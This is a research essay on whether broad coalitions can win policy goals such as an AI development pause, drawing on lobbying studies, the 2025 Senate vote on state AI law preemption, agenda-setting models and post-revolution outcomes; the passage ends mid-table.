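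*Why Civil Resistance Works*, by Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, argues that the variety of a campaign's participants matters as well as their number. Soldiers and officials are more likely to have friends or relatives in a crowd drawn from every part of society, and so are more likely to refuse orders to attack it. The book's statistical evidence is stronger for size than for variety, where it relies more on case studies of Iran, the Palestinian territories, the Philippines and Burma. Large crowds are usually varied, which makes the two effects hard to separate. People are also more likely to join campaigns that already look likely to win, which may explain part of the link between size and success. In 2020, Chenoweth reported that fewer than 34% of non-violent campaigns had succeeded since 2010, even though mass protest had become more common.

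Beissinger reached a similar conclusion in *The Revolutionary City* (2022), which covers 345 revolutionary episodes since 1900. Revolts that brought large crowds into city centres behind broad civic demands removed governments more often than other revolts did, regardless of what they achieved afterwards.

These findings apply only partly to AI. A pause needs enough legislators' votes to become law, whereas a dictator falls when the police and army stop obeying. The closest equivalents to a soldier who refuses to shoot would be a senator who defies party leaders or an engineer who refuses to train a model. A varied movement might reach more such senators and engineers, but neither book tested that.

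### Why breadth helps and what it costs

In Lorenz's theory, a varied coalition could influence a committee chair who has never met most of its members by raising her estimate of a bill's chance of passing. The model assumes that a chair has time for only a few bills and ranks them by multiplying the value she places on each by its chance of passing. Suppose she values one bill at 10 and gives it a 10% chance, and values another at 4 and gives it a 50% chance. The first scores 1 and the second scores 2, so she takes up the second. If a broad coalition then persuades her that the first bill has a 30% chance, its score rises to 3 and she ranks it above the second.

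The coalition in this example changed the chair's estimate of the bill's odds but not her opinion of the bill. If she thought a pause would do harm, evidence that it might pass would give her more reason to block it. A broad coalition can persuade a sympathetic chair to give a pause higher priority, but the campaign still needs to find a chair who supports the idea.

A varied coalition also has access to more decision makers, because legislators listen to the groups that matter in their own districts. A union can reach some of them and an evangelical church others. According to Lorenz, Phinney also argues that partners bring different skills and contacts, and that legislators take a varied coalition seriously because it is hard to hold together. Heaney and Leifeld argue in *Contributions by Interest Groups to Lobbying Coalitions* that groups may also contribute more to a coalition with members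 from both parties if they see the mix as a sign that it will win.

Diverse coalitions are hard to hold together. Dwidar warns in Convergence's *Winning Coalitions Have the Right Kinds of Differences* that they have more conflict, and that richer organisations tend to take the leading positions and push weaker ones out of important decisions. Coalitions with settled rules for membership and decisions handle these problems better. About 45% of the social justice coalitions in Dwidar's research were informal and short-lived, and these tended to be less successful. The AI coalition is closer to the informal kind because it has no agreed procedure for settling disputes.

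Each additional group with a veto also makes agreement less likely. Suppose seven groups each have an 80% chance of accepting a proposed clause, and decide independently. All seven will accept it only about 21% of the time (0.8⁷). The organisers can keep negotiating, which takes time, or replace the clause with something vague that everyone can sign. They can also decide by majority vote, but then the losers may leave, making the coalition less varied.

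### Blocking and enacting

A coalition that only wants to stop something can avoid most of these negotiations. In 1995, the Republican welfare reform plan included a "family cap", which would have denied extra payments to mothers who had another child while on welfare. A similar proposal in Maryland brought together groups on opposite sides of the abortion debate, according to Capital News Service's *family cap unifies abortion debates two sides* (1995). Maryland Right to Life feared the cap would push poor women into abortions, and wanted to "get abortion out of welfare reform". Planned Parenthood opposed it because it thought the government should not interfere in decisions about having children.

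The US Senate removed the national version of the cap that September. Los Angeles Times' *Senate Rejects 'Family Cap' in Welfare Reform Debate* reports that Catholic bishops welcomed the vote out of concern about abortion, and that governors of both parties welcomed it because they disliked federal interference. The two groups did not have to agree on what poor mothers should receive. The Senate then passed the rest of the bill by 87 to 12, which would end six decades of guaranteed assistance to poor families (Education Week, 1995). Opponents of the cap who also wanted to keep that guarantee therefore lost the vote on the larger bill.

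Dwidar's book gives two more recent examples. In 2018, oil industry associations and environmental justice groups jointly opposed a change to the rules on selling petrol with 15% ethanol, and got it rescinded. In 2022, about forty organisations from both sides of politics persuaded voters in Kansas, a conservative state, to reject a constitutional amendment that would have let legislators ban abortion. The voters could reject it without agreeing on anything else.

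The American system of government makes such wins easier. A bill needs the approval of committees, both chambers and usually the president, and Lorenz notes that any one of these can kill it. A varied opposition is more likely to have allies in at least one of them. In LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress*, Lorenz points to the failed attempt to repeal the Affordable Care Act, where opponents of repeal represented a much wider range of interests than supporters did.

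The lobbying studies do not test whether mixed coalitions are good at blocking policies and bad at enacting them. Lorenz subtracts the diversity of a bill's opponents from that of its supporters, so adding an interest to one side has the same effect in the model as removing one from the other. Junk mainly compares prominent issues with obscure ones. Dwidar's method can hardly detect blocking, because when a group persuades an agency to abandon a rule, there is no final text to match with the group's comment.

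Much of the statistical evidence is about getting something adopted, whether a bill through committee or a sentence into a regulation. Dwidar also describes coalitions that changed the law, such as the business groups, churches and Black Lives Matter activists who persuaded Mississippi's legislators to remove the Confederate emblem from the state flag in 2020. Those groups, however, agreed on that particular change. Mixed coalitions plausibly have an advantage in blocking, given how legislatures work and cases like the family cap, but this is not a measured effect.

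### The Senate vote on state AI laws

The clearest AI example began in May 2025, when the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. This moratorium, as supporters called it, would have paused regulation rather than AI development. Supporters argued that companies could not work under fifty different sets of rules. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, rewrote the clause to pressure states through federal broadband money.

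Opponents of the ten-year ban had different reasons and different plans for AI. Forty state attorneys general from both parties wanted to keep enforcing their consumer protection laws. Seventeen Republican governors objected to the federal government taking power from the states. Children's groups worried about chatbots, musicians about imitations of their voices, and unions about their members' jobs. AI safety organisations wanted states to be free to act while Congress did nothing. Bannon's populists opposed a favour to big technology companies. Dario Amodei, the head of the frontier AI developer Anthropic, also argued publicly against the ban.

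Senator Marsha Blackburn is a Republican from Tennessee, a state with many musicians. She briefly accepted a compromise with Cruz that would have shortened the moratorium to five years and exempted some laws, but withdrew after many of these groups objected. On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to remove the moratorium from the budget bill. A few hours later, it passed the rest of the bill 51 to 50.

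The opposition was weaker than the margin suggests, because even Cruz voted for removal once the compromise had collapsed. As with the family cap, senators could also drop one unpopular clause and still pass the bill they cared about. But the coalition's breadth probably mattered, because Democrats and their allies held 47 of the 100 seats and needed at least four Republicans for a majority. Objections from Republican governors and conservative activists gave Republican senators a reason to break with the bill's supporters that Democratic objections could not.

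The fight continued after the win. Late in 2025, Republican leaders in the House tried to put federal preemption, meaning national rules that override state laws, into the annual defence bill. Members of both parties objected again, and the leaders left it out. On 11 December, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold broadband money from some states. The order could not repeal any state law by itself, but it moved part of the fight away from Congress, where opponents of preemption had won twice. In March 2026, the White House published recommendations for a law that would override many state rules. Meanwhile, Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million from technology investors and executives, was supporting candidates who favoured a single national standard. Opponents have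 to block every attempt at preemption, because a single federal law would be enough to override the state rules.

A campaign for a pause would have the harder task, because it would need to pass a bill, while the companies and their allies would only need to block it. The companies could assemble their own mixed coalition of investors, construction unions that want data-centre jobs, patients hoping for new medicines and officials worried about China. These groups would need to agree only on opposing the pause, not on how to govern AI. The campaigners would also have to rebuild much of their own coalition, because a governor who defended a state's right to regulate chatbots has not committed to a pause on training them.

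## Who sets the agenda after such a coalition wins?

When a coalition wins by rejecting something, someone still has to write the replacement. The other members can often only accept or refuse it, so they have less influence than they may have expected. Voting theory shows how much the drafter can get from a majority that wants something else, but not who the drafter will be. The best evidence on that comes from revolutions.

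### A single proposal

In many American school districts, officials propose a budget and residents can only approve or reject it. If residents reject it, spending falls back to a level set by law, which can be zero. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, worked out which budgets can pass under these rules. If the fallback is zero, officials who want a large budget can ask for more than most residents would choose, because residents would rather overpay than have no schools.

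The same reasoning applies to AI rules. Suppose that on a scale from 0 (no limits on AI) to 10 (a permanent ban), the status quo is 1 and the median voter, who has as many people on one side as on the other, wants a 5. If everyone prefers whichever option is nearer to their own ideal, a proposal passes whenever the median voter accepts it. The status quo is 4 points from her ideal, so she accepts any proposal from 1 to 9. An agenda setter who wants light licensing at 2 can therefore get it, and one who wants a near-total ban at 8 can get that from the same voters.

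With the status quo at 4, the median voter accepts only proposals from 4 to 6. A setter who wants 8 can get only 6, and one who wants 2 will leave the rule at 4. In general, the acceptable range is twice as wide as the distance between the status quo and the median voter's ideal, so a setter can obtain more when the status quo is hated. Because a negative coalition is held together by anger at the status quo, whoever writes the replacement has more power when that anger is stronger.

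Oregon provided a test of the theory. Before 1987, a school district there often fell back to very low or zero spending if its voters rejected the budget. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed at least the previous year's amount. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal's *The twilight of the setter?* found that the safety net sharply limited officials' ability to use the fallback as a threat.

The basic model has one vote, full turnout, no rival proposals, and a setter who knows exactly what voters will accept. Relaxing these assumptions can help or hurt the setter. Ignorance among voters can help, because a setter gains little by moderating a proposal whose contents they can't judge. Lupia (1992) describes conditions under which uncertain voters have to choose between the status quo and the setter's favourite policy, even if neither is close to what any of them wants.

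A supermajority requirement hurts the setter. If two-thirds of voters have to agree, and the voter who completes the two-thirds wants a 3, nothing above 5 can pass. Later votes can also reverse the setter's gains. Once the policy is at 8, the median voter will accept anything from 2 to 8, so a rival who controls the next proposal can bring it down to 2.

### The order of votes

When coalition members' preferences fall along a single scale, the median voter limits what an agenda setter can do. That limit can disappear when members want different kinds of things. For example, a coalition might contain three equally large factions choosing among three possible laws, only one of which can pass.

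| Faction | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety campaigners | Pause | Labour law | Data-centre ban |
| Unions | Labour law | Data-centre ban | Pause |
| Local residents | Data-centre ban | Pause | Labour law |

The pause beats the labour law by two factions to one, because the safety campaigners and the residents both prefer it. The labour law beats the data-centre ban, which in turn beats the pause. Political scientists call this a voting cycle. No law beats both of the others, so the result depends on the order of votes. A chair who wants the pause first holds a vote between the labour law and the data-centre ban, and then puts the winner, the labour law, against the pause. A chair who wants either of the other laws can get it by saving it for last.

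*General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) proved that cycles are normal once a policy has several dimensions. A chain of majority votes can lead from almost any policy to almost any other. In principle, a chair could lead voters step by step to a result they all like less than the policy they started with.

This assumes that people vote on each proposal without thinking about the next one. Unions that looked ahead would see that the labour law would lose to the pause, so they would support the data-centre ban in the first vote instead, and the ban would then beat the pause. The order of the votes would still decide the result, but the chair's plan would have backfired.

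Looking ahead protects voters less if the chair can choose each proposal after seeing the previous result. Suppose the data-centre ban is in force and two votes remain. The chair likes the pause best and the labour law second, and she proposes the labour law. If the residents help defeat it, she will propose it again in the last vote, when the safety campaigners and unions will pass it. If the residents let it pass now, she will propose the pause next, which they prefer to the labour law. The residents therefore vote to replace the ban, their favourite policy, with the labour law, and the pause passes in the last vote.

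Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, proved a general version of this result. With enough rounds of voting, the setter always gets her favourite policy if, for every other policy, there is an alternative that both she and a majority prefer. That condition almost always holds when the policy has at least three dimensions, and it usually fails with fewer. It also holds if the setter can add payments to her proposals, in which case three rounds are enough under majority rule. A setter therefore has good reason to combine separate issues in one negotiation. She also needs a deadline, because her power shrinks if voters can reopen the question indefinitely.

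Actual votes are probably less chaotic than these proofs suggest. Feld, Grofman and Miller show in *Limits on Agenda Control* that it is much easier to lead voters towards the centre of their opinions than away from it, and they expect most realistic agendas to end up there. But if a coalition's members have very different aims, the centre may be a compromise that nobody campaigned for.

### Seven revolutions

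The models start with an agenda setter already in place. After a revolution, several groups may compete for that position, and there are at least four theories about which of them wins. The winner could be the best-organised faction, the people with weapons, the officials who inherit the state's institutions, or the moderates whom everyone can tolerate. The table shows what happened in seven countries.

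| Revolution | Who joined | Who took control | Decisive steps | Who lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, 1979 | Clerics, merchants, liberals, leftists, striking workers | Ayatollah Khomeini and allied clerics | A yes-or-no referendum, then a clerical majority in the assembly that wrote the constitution | Liberals, then the left |
| Ukraine, 2004 | Nationalists and socialists opposed to Kuchma | Yushchenko and Tymoshenko, later Yanukovych | The Orange leaders' split, then elections | Both Orange leaders |
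| Egypt, 2011 | Youth groups, much of the middle class, the Muslim Brotherhood | The army, the Brotherhood, then the army again | Army takeover, elections, coup | Youth groups, then the Brotherhood |
| Tunisia, 2011 | Workers, students, the unemployed, unions, lawyers | An elected assembly, later President Saied | Elections, then the suspension of parliament in 2021 | The old ruling party, later most other parties |
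| Bangladesh, 2024 | Students, opposition parties, Islamists | An interim government, then the Bangladesh Nationalist Party (BNP) | Election of February 2026 | The former ruling party; student leaders are in opposition |
| Nepal, 2025 | Mostly young people angry about corruption | An interim government, then Balendra Shah's party | Election of March 2026 | The established parties |
| Madagascar, 2025 | Young people, city councillors, later soldiers | Colonel Michaël Randrianirina | An army unit's revolt and a court ruling | The president, and young protesters who wanted a new system |

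### Control by force

Soldiers decided the outcome most directly in Madagascar, where protests over water and power cuts began on 25 September 2025. *Quand la rupture populaire devient une trajectoire de pouvoir* (2026), an opinion article in Madagascar-Tribune, says the young protesters had no common programme. It argues that the lack of central leadership made the movement hard to suppress but less able to plan for what came after.

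Madagascar's protests had stalled under heavy repression when soldiers from an army unit called Capsat left their camp to protect the crowds. President Andry Rajoelina fled, and four Capsat officers took charge of the state, according to Paingotra's *Un an de Refondation* (2026). The constitutional court then gave the president's powers to one of them, Colonel Randrianirina, but had reservations about a stand-in keeping them for long, according to allAfrica's *Un an après, la décision de la HCC* (2026). The new rulers promised a 24-month transition. Oeil d'Afrique's *Transition à Madagascar* (2026) reports that a year later, no binding text had fixed that period and Randrianirina had ruled out any "political dialogue". The people meant to run a national consultation, the first step towards elections, were still in training.

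In Egypt, the army took power from Hosni Mubarak on 11 February 2011 and became the agenda setter. In March, the generals put a package of constitutional amendments to a yes-or-no vote, and 77% of voters approved it. It scheduled elections before the drafting of a new constitution. Many of the young organisers opposed it because they needed time to build parties. But the package was hard to reject because a "no" would have left the generals in power without an agreed timetable.

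The Muslim Brotherhood had spent decades building an organisation, and its party won nearly half the seats in parliament. In the first round of the 2012 presidential election, its candidate, Mohamed Morsi, came first with about 25%, just ahead of Mubarak's last prime minister. More than half the voters had chosen neither man, but in the runoff they had to pick one of the two or stay at home, and Morsi won narrowly.

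A year later, liberals, a rival Islamist party and supporters of the old government backed the army when it removed Morsi. This was another negative coalition, and like the one in 2011, it ended with the army in charge. The security forces killed hundreds of Morsi's supporters, and a court banned one of the main youth groups behind the 2011 protests. Each civilian group had at some point welcomed the army's help against a rival.

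Armed force does not always decide who sets the agenda. Tunisia's army refused to rescue Zine El Abidine Ben Ali in 2011 but did not take office. Parties, unions and lawyers negotiated the election rules on a joint commission. The Islamist party Ennahda, which had done little to start the uprising, then won 89 of the 217 seats in the assembly that would write the constitution. Passing a constitution without a referendum required two-thirds of the votes, so Ennahda needed support from other parties. After the murders of two opposition politicians in 2013, the main union federation and three other organisations brokered a deal for Ennahda to hand the government over to a neutral cabinet. In January 2014, the assembly approved a compromise constitution with 200 votes.

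Tunisia's outcome changed after that month, so anyone who measured the divergence then would have called the country a success too early. In July 2021, President Kais Saied suspended parliament with the army's support, two years after voters had elected him as an independent. He then wrote his own constitution and put it to a yes-or-no vote. About 95% of voters approved it, but turnout was only about 30%.

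### Control by organisation

Iran's clerics had a network of mosques and a leader, Khomeini, whom the whole opposition recognised. They soon also had armed committees and the Revolutionary Guards, so the case supports both the organisation theory and the force theory. The Shah left in January 1979, and Khomeini chose a moderate, Mehdi Bazargan, to lead the provisional government. Bazargan wanted to offer voters a "democratic Islamic republic", but Khomeini would not allow the word "democratic".

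In March 1979, Iranians voted yes or no to replacing the monarchy with an Islamic republic. Nobody had yet published a constitution, so voters could not know what form the republic would take. Officials reported that over 98% voted yes. The vote resembles the agenda setter model with an extremely unpopular status quo. Some liberals and leftists boycotted it, and pressure on voters may also have raised the yes share.

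The liberals then made a serious mistake. A draft constitution published in June gave clerics no supreme role, and Khomeini was willing to hold a referendum on it straight away. Bazargan's allies and many secular groups insisted on the more democratic procedure of having an elected assembly discuss it first, without considering who would control the assembly. Clerics won most of the seats and rewrote the draft to put a senior cleric above the elected government. Bazargan resigned in November, and by 1983 the new state had crushed the main left-wing parties.

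Khomeini had led the opposition from exile, so the Iranian revolution is not a simple case of an outsider capturing a movement. The outcome was close to what he had hoped for, but for his secular allies the gap between hopes and outcome was one of the largest on record.

Nepal is the best counterexample to the organisation theory. On 8 September 2025, security forces killed 19 people at a protest against corruption and a ban on social media. Crowds burned down government buildings the next day, and the prime minister, KP Sharma Oli, resigned. *A generational change in Nepali politics* (Rana, 2026) describes how young protest leaders chose a former chief justice, Sushila Karki, to head an interim government, with the support of thousands of people in an informal poll on the chat platform Discord. Karki held elections within six months as planned. The Rastriya Swatantra Party (RSP), which was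 less than four years old, won 182 of 275 seats against far more established parties.

The RSP won largely because of Balendra Shah, a rapper and engineer who was then mayor of Kathmandu. According to the Nepali profile *प्रधानमन्त्री बालेनको राजनीतिक उडान* (सापेक्ष, 2026), Shah did not take part in the protests directly but had the trust of the young people who did. He joined the party only in December 2025. The protesters never organised a strong party of their own, but they had a say in both choices of prime minister, which is more than protesters in Madagascar had.

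It is harder to say whether they got what they wanted. Shah's government arrested Oli at once over the September deaths, though Rana mentions concerns that it did so without a judge's warrant. IANS's *Gen-Z revolution changes Nepal's politics, but economy struggles to keep pace* (2026) reports that the economy had hardly changed after a year. The landslide has also not settled who sets Nepal's agenda. The Kathmandu Post's *Who is the real prime minister?* (2026) points out that the constitution puts Shah in charge of the government, but new party rules give the party's chair, Rabi Lamichhane, extraordinary power. In November 2026 Lamichhane criticised the government for removing the police chief and detaining journalists, and suggested that the party could step in.

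### Control through the existing state

Beissinger says on the podcast Democracy Paradox that fast urban revolutions leave the old state largely intact. The winners inherit its institutions, officials and corruption, and people who know how to use those institutions have an advantage.

Ukraine's old elite limited the Orange leaders' power even before they took office. In December 2004, parliament passed the rules for a fair repeat election in one package with constitutional changes that moved power from the president to parliament. The package gave Viktor Yushchenko a chance to win the presidency but weakened the office from 2006. Yushchenko appointed Yulia Tymoshenko as prime minister and dismissed her after seven months. Viktor Yanukovych's party came first in the 2006 parliamentary election, and he became prime minister when the Socialists left the Orange side. In 2010 he won the presidency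 that the protesters had denied him, while Yushchenko received about 5% of the vote.

Beissinger finds that the protesters went back to the separate parties they had come from instead of returning to the streets to defend the revolution's ideals. The Orange coalition's leaders lost control by fighting each other, so nobody had to capture the coalition.

Opposition parties in Bangladesh tried to prevent this kind of drift by agreeing on a programme first. After student protests drove out Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina in August 2024, an interim government under the economist Muhammad Yunus took over. Its July National Charter grew out of 11 reform commissions and months of talks with about 30 parties, according to The Daily Star's *Citizens have already answered the ‘amendment or reform’ question* (2026). Nearly 69% of voters approved the reforms in a referendum on 12 February 2026, the same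 day they elected a parliament.

After the BNP won the parliamentary election, the agreement began to break down. The interim government had ordered members of parliament to take a second oath as members of a Constitutional Reform Council, which would carry out the Charter. *July Charter, referendum must form basis of dialogue with government* (2026) reports that BNP members refused, while members of the alliance led by the Islamist party Jamaat-e-Islami took the oath. Hossain (2026), in *Who has the mandate to change Bangladesh’s Constitution*, writes that both sides want major changes, but the BNP wants to make them through ordinary parliamentary amendments.

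The BNP's route would let its own majority decide which changes come up for a vote and how they are worded. Its secretary general says the party will implement every "agreed" provision (The Daily Star, *Opposition misleading people over July Charter*, 2026), but the BNP had formally objected to some of them. Supporters of the Charter can argue that voters approved it directly, and the BNP can reply that voters gave it a majority on the same day. By late November, Prime Minister Tarique Rahman had begun talks with the opposition, including the National Citizen Party, which former student leaders founded.

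### Leaders who kept control

Fidel Castro led the guerrillas who overthrew Cuba's dictator in January 1959, and he was still in power more than 45 years later. Many moderates had supported him, and the first cabinet was full of them. But Castro commanded the rebel army. He became prime minister in February and forced the moderate president out in July, and he never held the free elections he had promised.

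The discipline that Beissinger attributes to guerrilla movements helps explain why Castro did not share Yushchenko's fate. Guerrillas can also recover from terrible mistakes, as Castro's did after his boat landed in the wrong place in 1956 and the army killed or captured most of his men within days. But a leader who stays in control may still break his promises, and the Cuban liberals lost as completely as the Iranian ones.

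The African National Congress (ANC) treated its partners better in South Africa. It led an alliance of communists, trade unions and community groups against apartheid, and won the country's first democratic election in 1994 with about 63% of the vote. Beforehand, the ANC and the outgoing government had agreed on 34 principles that the new constitution had to follow. The Constitutional Court could enforce them, and in September 1996 it sent the first text back for changes. ANC supporters got equal votes and a strong bill of rights, but the alliance's left wing did not get the nationalised mines and banks that the movement had called for in the 1950s.

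South Africa's 34 principles and Bangladesh's July Charter were both meant to settle the terms of reform before an election. The South African principles bound the winner because a court could reject a constitution that broke them, but the Charter depended on a council that the winning party could refuse to join. The ANC, South Africa's winning party, also had less reason to resist, since it had negotiated the principles and expected to govern under them.

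### Which patterns hold

The agenda setter won every yes-or-no referendum described here, with between 69% and 98% of the vote. The agenda setter model predicts this, but the results are weak evidence for the model because governments rarely call votes they expect to lose, and the referendums in Iran and Tunisia faced boycotts. A setter can also win the vote and then lose control of what follows. Bangladesh's interim government wrote the referendum question but had to leave office just as implementation began.

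In Egypt, Bangladesh and Madagascar, the people who organised the crowds had no strong party or army of their own and did not end up in charge. In Nepal, the protesters' influence came from choosing leaders rather than from governing. These movements' loose structure had helped them win, since the police could not stop the protests by arresting a few leaders. But turning a loose movement into a party takes time, and an early election or a quick takeover can come first. A campaign for an AI law does not have to worry about a military takeover, but it could face the same problem if lawmakers start drafting before its members have agreed on a text.

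Early control often did not last. Yushchenko seemed to have won in Ukraine in 2005, and so did the Brotherhood in Egypt in 2012. The outcomes in Bangladesh, Nepal and Madagascar are therefore provisional. Researchers also know less about this stage than about any other because, as Beissinger notes in his review of the field, they have written far more about the causes of revolutions than about their consequences.

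None of the four theories about who prevails fits all the cases. The army mattered most in Egypt and Madagascar, but it left politics to civilians in Ukraine and, for a decade, in Tunisia. Strong organisation helped the clerics in Iran but did not save the old parties in Nepal.

Moderates had the least consistent record. In the 1930s, the historian Crane Brinton argued that moderates take over first after a revolution and radicals then push them aside. Iran and Cuba followed that sequence closely. Ukraine's moderates lost to the old elite instead, while the caretakers in Nepal and Bangladesh held elections and left office. Iran's Bazargan had no forces of his own and faced a rival with greater authority and armed supporters. Nepal's Karki had a narrow task, a deadline and no party to keep in power, so the other factions had less reason to remove her.

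## How often do outcomes differ from what participants wanted?

Nobody has counted how often the members of a winning coalition get what they wanted. Researchers have measured related things, mainly whether countries became more democratic after an uprising or an election, and whether protest groups won concessions. Their results suggest that winning coalitions often achieve their members' main shared aim, at least for a while, but are much less reliable at delivering the other changes members hoped for.

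### Revolutions since 1900

The 345 revolutionary episodes in Beissinger's *The Revolutionary City* run from 1900 to 2014, according to Thomson's (2023) review of the same title. Because they include failed revolutions, Beissinger can compare a country after a successful revolution both with its own past and with countries where a revolution failed.

About two-fifths of the episodes since 1985 were what Beissinger calls urban civic revolutions, such as those in Kyiv and Cairo. When these revolutions succeed, political freedom and accountability are greater than under the old regime, Beissinger told Laczó. But for the first several years freedoms generally stay below the average for electoral democracies over the past century, and they tend to deteriorate over time. Corruption hardly changes and ends up about as high as in countries where such revolutions failed. The new governments are also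 less stable than those produced by social revolutions, such as China's, which set out to transform the class structure.

Of these data, the corruption result comes closest to measuring how much outcomes differ from what participants wanted. In both Egypt and Tunisia, more of the surveyed participants named corruption than political freedom as a main reason for the protests. If those crowds were typical, such revolutions usually bring no progress on corruption, which most participants rank among their main grievances, and some progress on political freedom, which fewer mention. But this result is an average, so corruption may have fallen in some countries and risen in others.

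Tarrow quotes Beissinger's conclusion that the impact of revolution has become "more precarious and uncertain" as revolutions have moved into the cities. This does not necessarily mean that outcomes now vary more widely. Social revolutions led to enormous losses of political freedom and more political killing, but also to greater equality and a strong state. Urban civic revolutions seem to produce smaller changes that are easier to reverse.

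### Democracy after nonviolent uprisings

*When Civil Resistance Succeeds* (Pinckney, 2018) covers only countries where a non-democratic regime had already broken down, so every case is at least a partial success. Unarmed mass campaigns started 78 of these transitions between 1945 and 2015, and 58 of the 78 (74%) ended in at least a minimal democracy, with basic free and fair elections. The same was true of only 74 (29%) of the 252 other transitions, which include armed rebellions, coups and reforms from above.

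Pinckney treated a country's transition as finished when its polyarchy score stopped changing quickly, which took between one and ten years, and then measured the outcome. The score runs from 0 to 1 and combines freedom of expression, freedom of association, the right to vote, the fairness of elections and the extent to which voters choose their leaders. Iran's score settled in 1986, seven years after the revolution, so he measured it in 1987. A researcher who had measured Iran in the summer of 1979, before clerics rewrote the draft constitution, might have been much more hopeful.

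Pinckney found that transitions that began nonviolently had final democracy scores about 0.16 higher than other transitions, after he controlled for economic development, ties to the West, democracy in the region and the country's own past. Both kinds began in equally undemocratic countries, with an average score of about 0.23, close to Iran's in 2016. This answers much of the sceptics' objection that peaceful protest may add little because the conditions that allow it also make democracy likely. But something he did not measure, such as a divided army, could still explain part of the difference.

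Bethke and Pinckney compared democracies that began with nonviolent resistance to similar ones that did not, and found that the gains came mainly from freedom of expression and freedom of association. Those freedoms help people campaign later for jobs or cleaner government, but do not guarantee that they will get either.

New democracies can also collapse. In *The democratic dividend of nonviolent resistance* (2016), Bayer, Bethke and Lambach found that democracies survived substantially longer if nonviolent resistance had helped bring them about. They attribute this to the habits of organisation that such campaigns pass on to the new regime. Pinckney reports their results as average lifespans of about 47 years for these democracies, 9 years for those that began without resistance and 5 for those that began with violent resistance. Many of the nonviolent cases date from the 1980s or later,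 so the 47-year figure must be partly a projection.

Combining the two studies gives a rough estimate of how many nonviolent transitions lead to democracies that last ten years. A democracy with an average life of 47 years has about a 19% chance of breaking down within ten years, if the risk is the same every year. Since 74% of nonviolent transitions produced democracies, about 60% would still be democratic a decade later. The estimate is rough because the studies select their cases differently.

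It may also be too optimistic for campaigns today. Dahl, Gleditsch and colleagues (2026), in *Only a Moment in Time*, tested whether the link between mass mobilisation and democracy was constant from 1900 to 2019. They found a clear positive effect only from the early 1980s to the mid-2010s, peaking in the late 1990s, and detected no effect before or after. Changes in where people protested, what their movements were like and how harshly governments responded did not explain the pattern.

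Their results for the earlier period fit the idea of divergence well. For most of the twentieth century, mobilisation made coup attempts and a ruler's loss of power more likely, but it did not detectably make democracy more likely. The decline since 2010 is different, because mobilisation no longer detectably affects the removal of rulers either. Protesters may now be winning less often, which is a separate problem from being disappointed after a win.

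### Opposition coalitions in elections

Elections allow a more direct test of coalitions, because researchers can compare united oppositions with divided ones. In *Bet on Big-Tent Opposition Electoral Coalitions to Defeat Democratic Backsliding*, Feldman and McCoy (2024) examined 80 elections between 2013 and mid-2023 in which the ruling party or its candidate had weakened democracy. They counted an alliance as a coalition only if it was unusual, for instance because its members had hostile or very different politics. Full coalitions won 50% of their elections, oppositions that made no such alliance won 23%, and those that tried to unite but only partly succeeded won 13%. These figures cover only election wins, and Feldman and McCoy note that the beaten party or leader may return, as happened in Sri Lanka.

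An influential article by Howard and Roessler had identified a united opposition as the most important cause of democratisation through elections. In *Opposition Coalitions and Democratization by Election*, Michael Wahman (2012) re-examined the claim with 251 elections, almost five times as many as in the original study, held by authoritarian governments in 86 countries from 1973 to 2004. United oppositions won more often, and democracy scores rose after the elections they won, but the gain was short-lived.

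Part of the gain came from the way experts score democracy. The standard indices tend to rise when an incumbent loses, so a country can look more democratic before its new government has changed anything (Wahman 2012, *Uniting Against Autocrats*). Over a longer period, Wahman found no clear difference in democratic performance between newly elected and re-elected governments. He also found that opposition parties were more likely to unite when the government was already weak, which partly explains why united oppositions won more often.

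Wahman (2015), in *Disappointing democrats*, explains why winners lose interest in reform. An opposition party that faces biased election rules has reason to demand fair ones, but once it is in office, the same rules help it stay there. In Zambia, the Movement for Multi-Party Democracy strongly criticised laws that let the government campaign with state resources, but did nothing to change them after it won in 1991. New governments in Kenya and Senegal likewise failed to carry out plans to reduce the president's powers. Kenya's winning coalition of 2002 broke up within three years, and the next election brought serious irregularities and unprecedented ethnic violence.

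Ghana did better after the opposition New Patriotic Party won in 2000. It was a single party with deep roots in society, and the party it defeated remained strong enough to keep watch on it. Wahman thinks that a loose coalition, which may fall apart before the next election, has more reason to hold on to unfair advantages. He also suggests that building such coalitions may have slowed democracy down by preventing stronger parties from developing. His evidence comes from a handful of African countries, which also differ in other ways.

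According to *When you come at the king*, a cross-national study of opposition coalitions, when an opposition does very well but fails to take power, the regime has both a reason to repress it and the means to do so. Studies of only winning coalitions therefore miss some of the worst results of building one.

### American protest groups

Of these studies, William Gamson's *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975) covers the groups most similar to a policy campaign. Gamson sampled 53 groups that tried to mobilise Americans for some change between 1800 and 1945. He asked whether each group's opponents came to accept it as a legitimate representative of the people it spoke for, and whether those people gained new advantages of the kind it sought. Combining the two answers gives four possible outcomes.

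| | New advantages | No new advantages |
|---|---|---|
| **Group accepted** | Full response: 20 groups (38%) | Co-optation: 5 groups (9%) |
| **Group not accepted** | Preemption: 6 groups (11%) | Collapse: 22 groups (42%) |

A government that put pause campaigners on an advisory council and then allowed companies to train whatever they liked would be co-opting them. If it refused to meet the campaigners but limited training anyway, that would be preemption. Someone who cares only about limiting training should be pleased with preemption, even though the campaigners would have had no say in writing the limits.

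About half of the groups (26 of 53) won new advantages. Of the 31 that achieved either kind of success, 11 (about 35%) achieved only one. These figures probably understate how often outcomes differed from what participants wanted, because "full response" does not mean a group got everything it asked for. Gamson also judged success by the group's aims, not by what each member privately wanted.

Gamson found that groups that split into factions did worse, and that groups trying to replace their opponents rarely succeeded. In a 1980 reanalysis, Jack Goldstone disputed Gamson's emphasis on organisation and argued that the timing of success depended mainly on national crises. Gamson's sample contains whole organisations, many with a clear programme, and few resembled the alliance against AI development.

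### The figures together

| Study | Cases | Comparison | When measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beissinger | 345 revolutionary episodes, 1900–2014 | The old regime; failed revolutions; average democracies | First several years and later | After urban civic revolutions, freedoms rise and tend to erode, corruption barely changes, governments are less stable |
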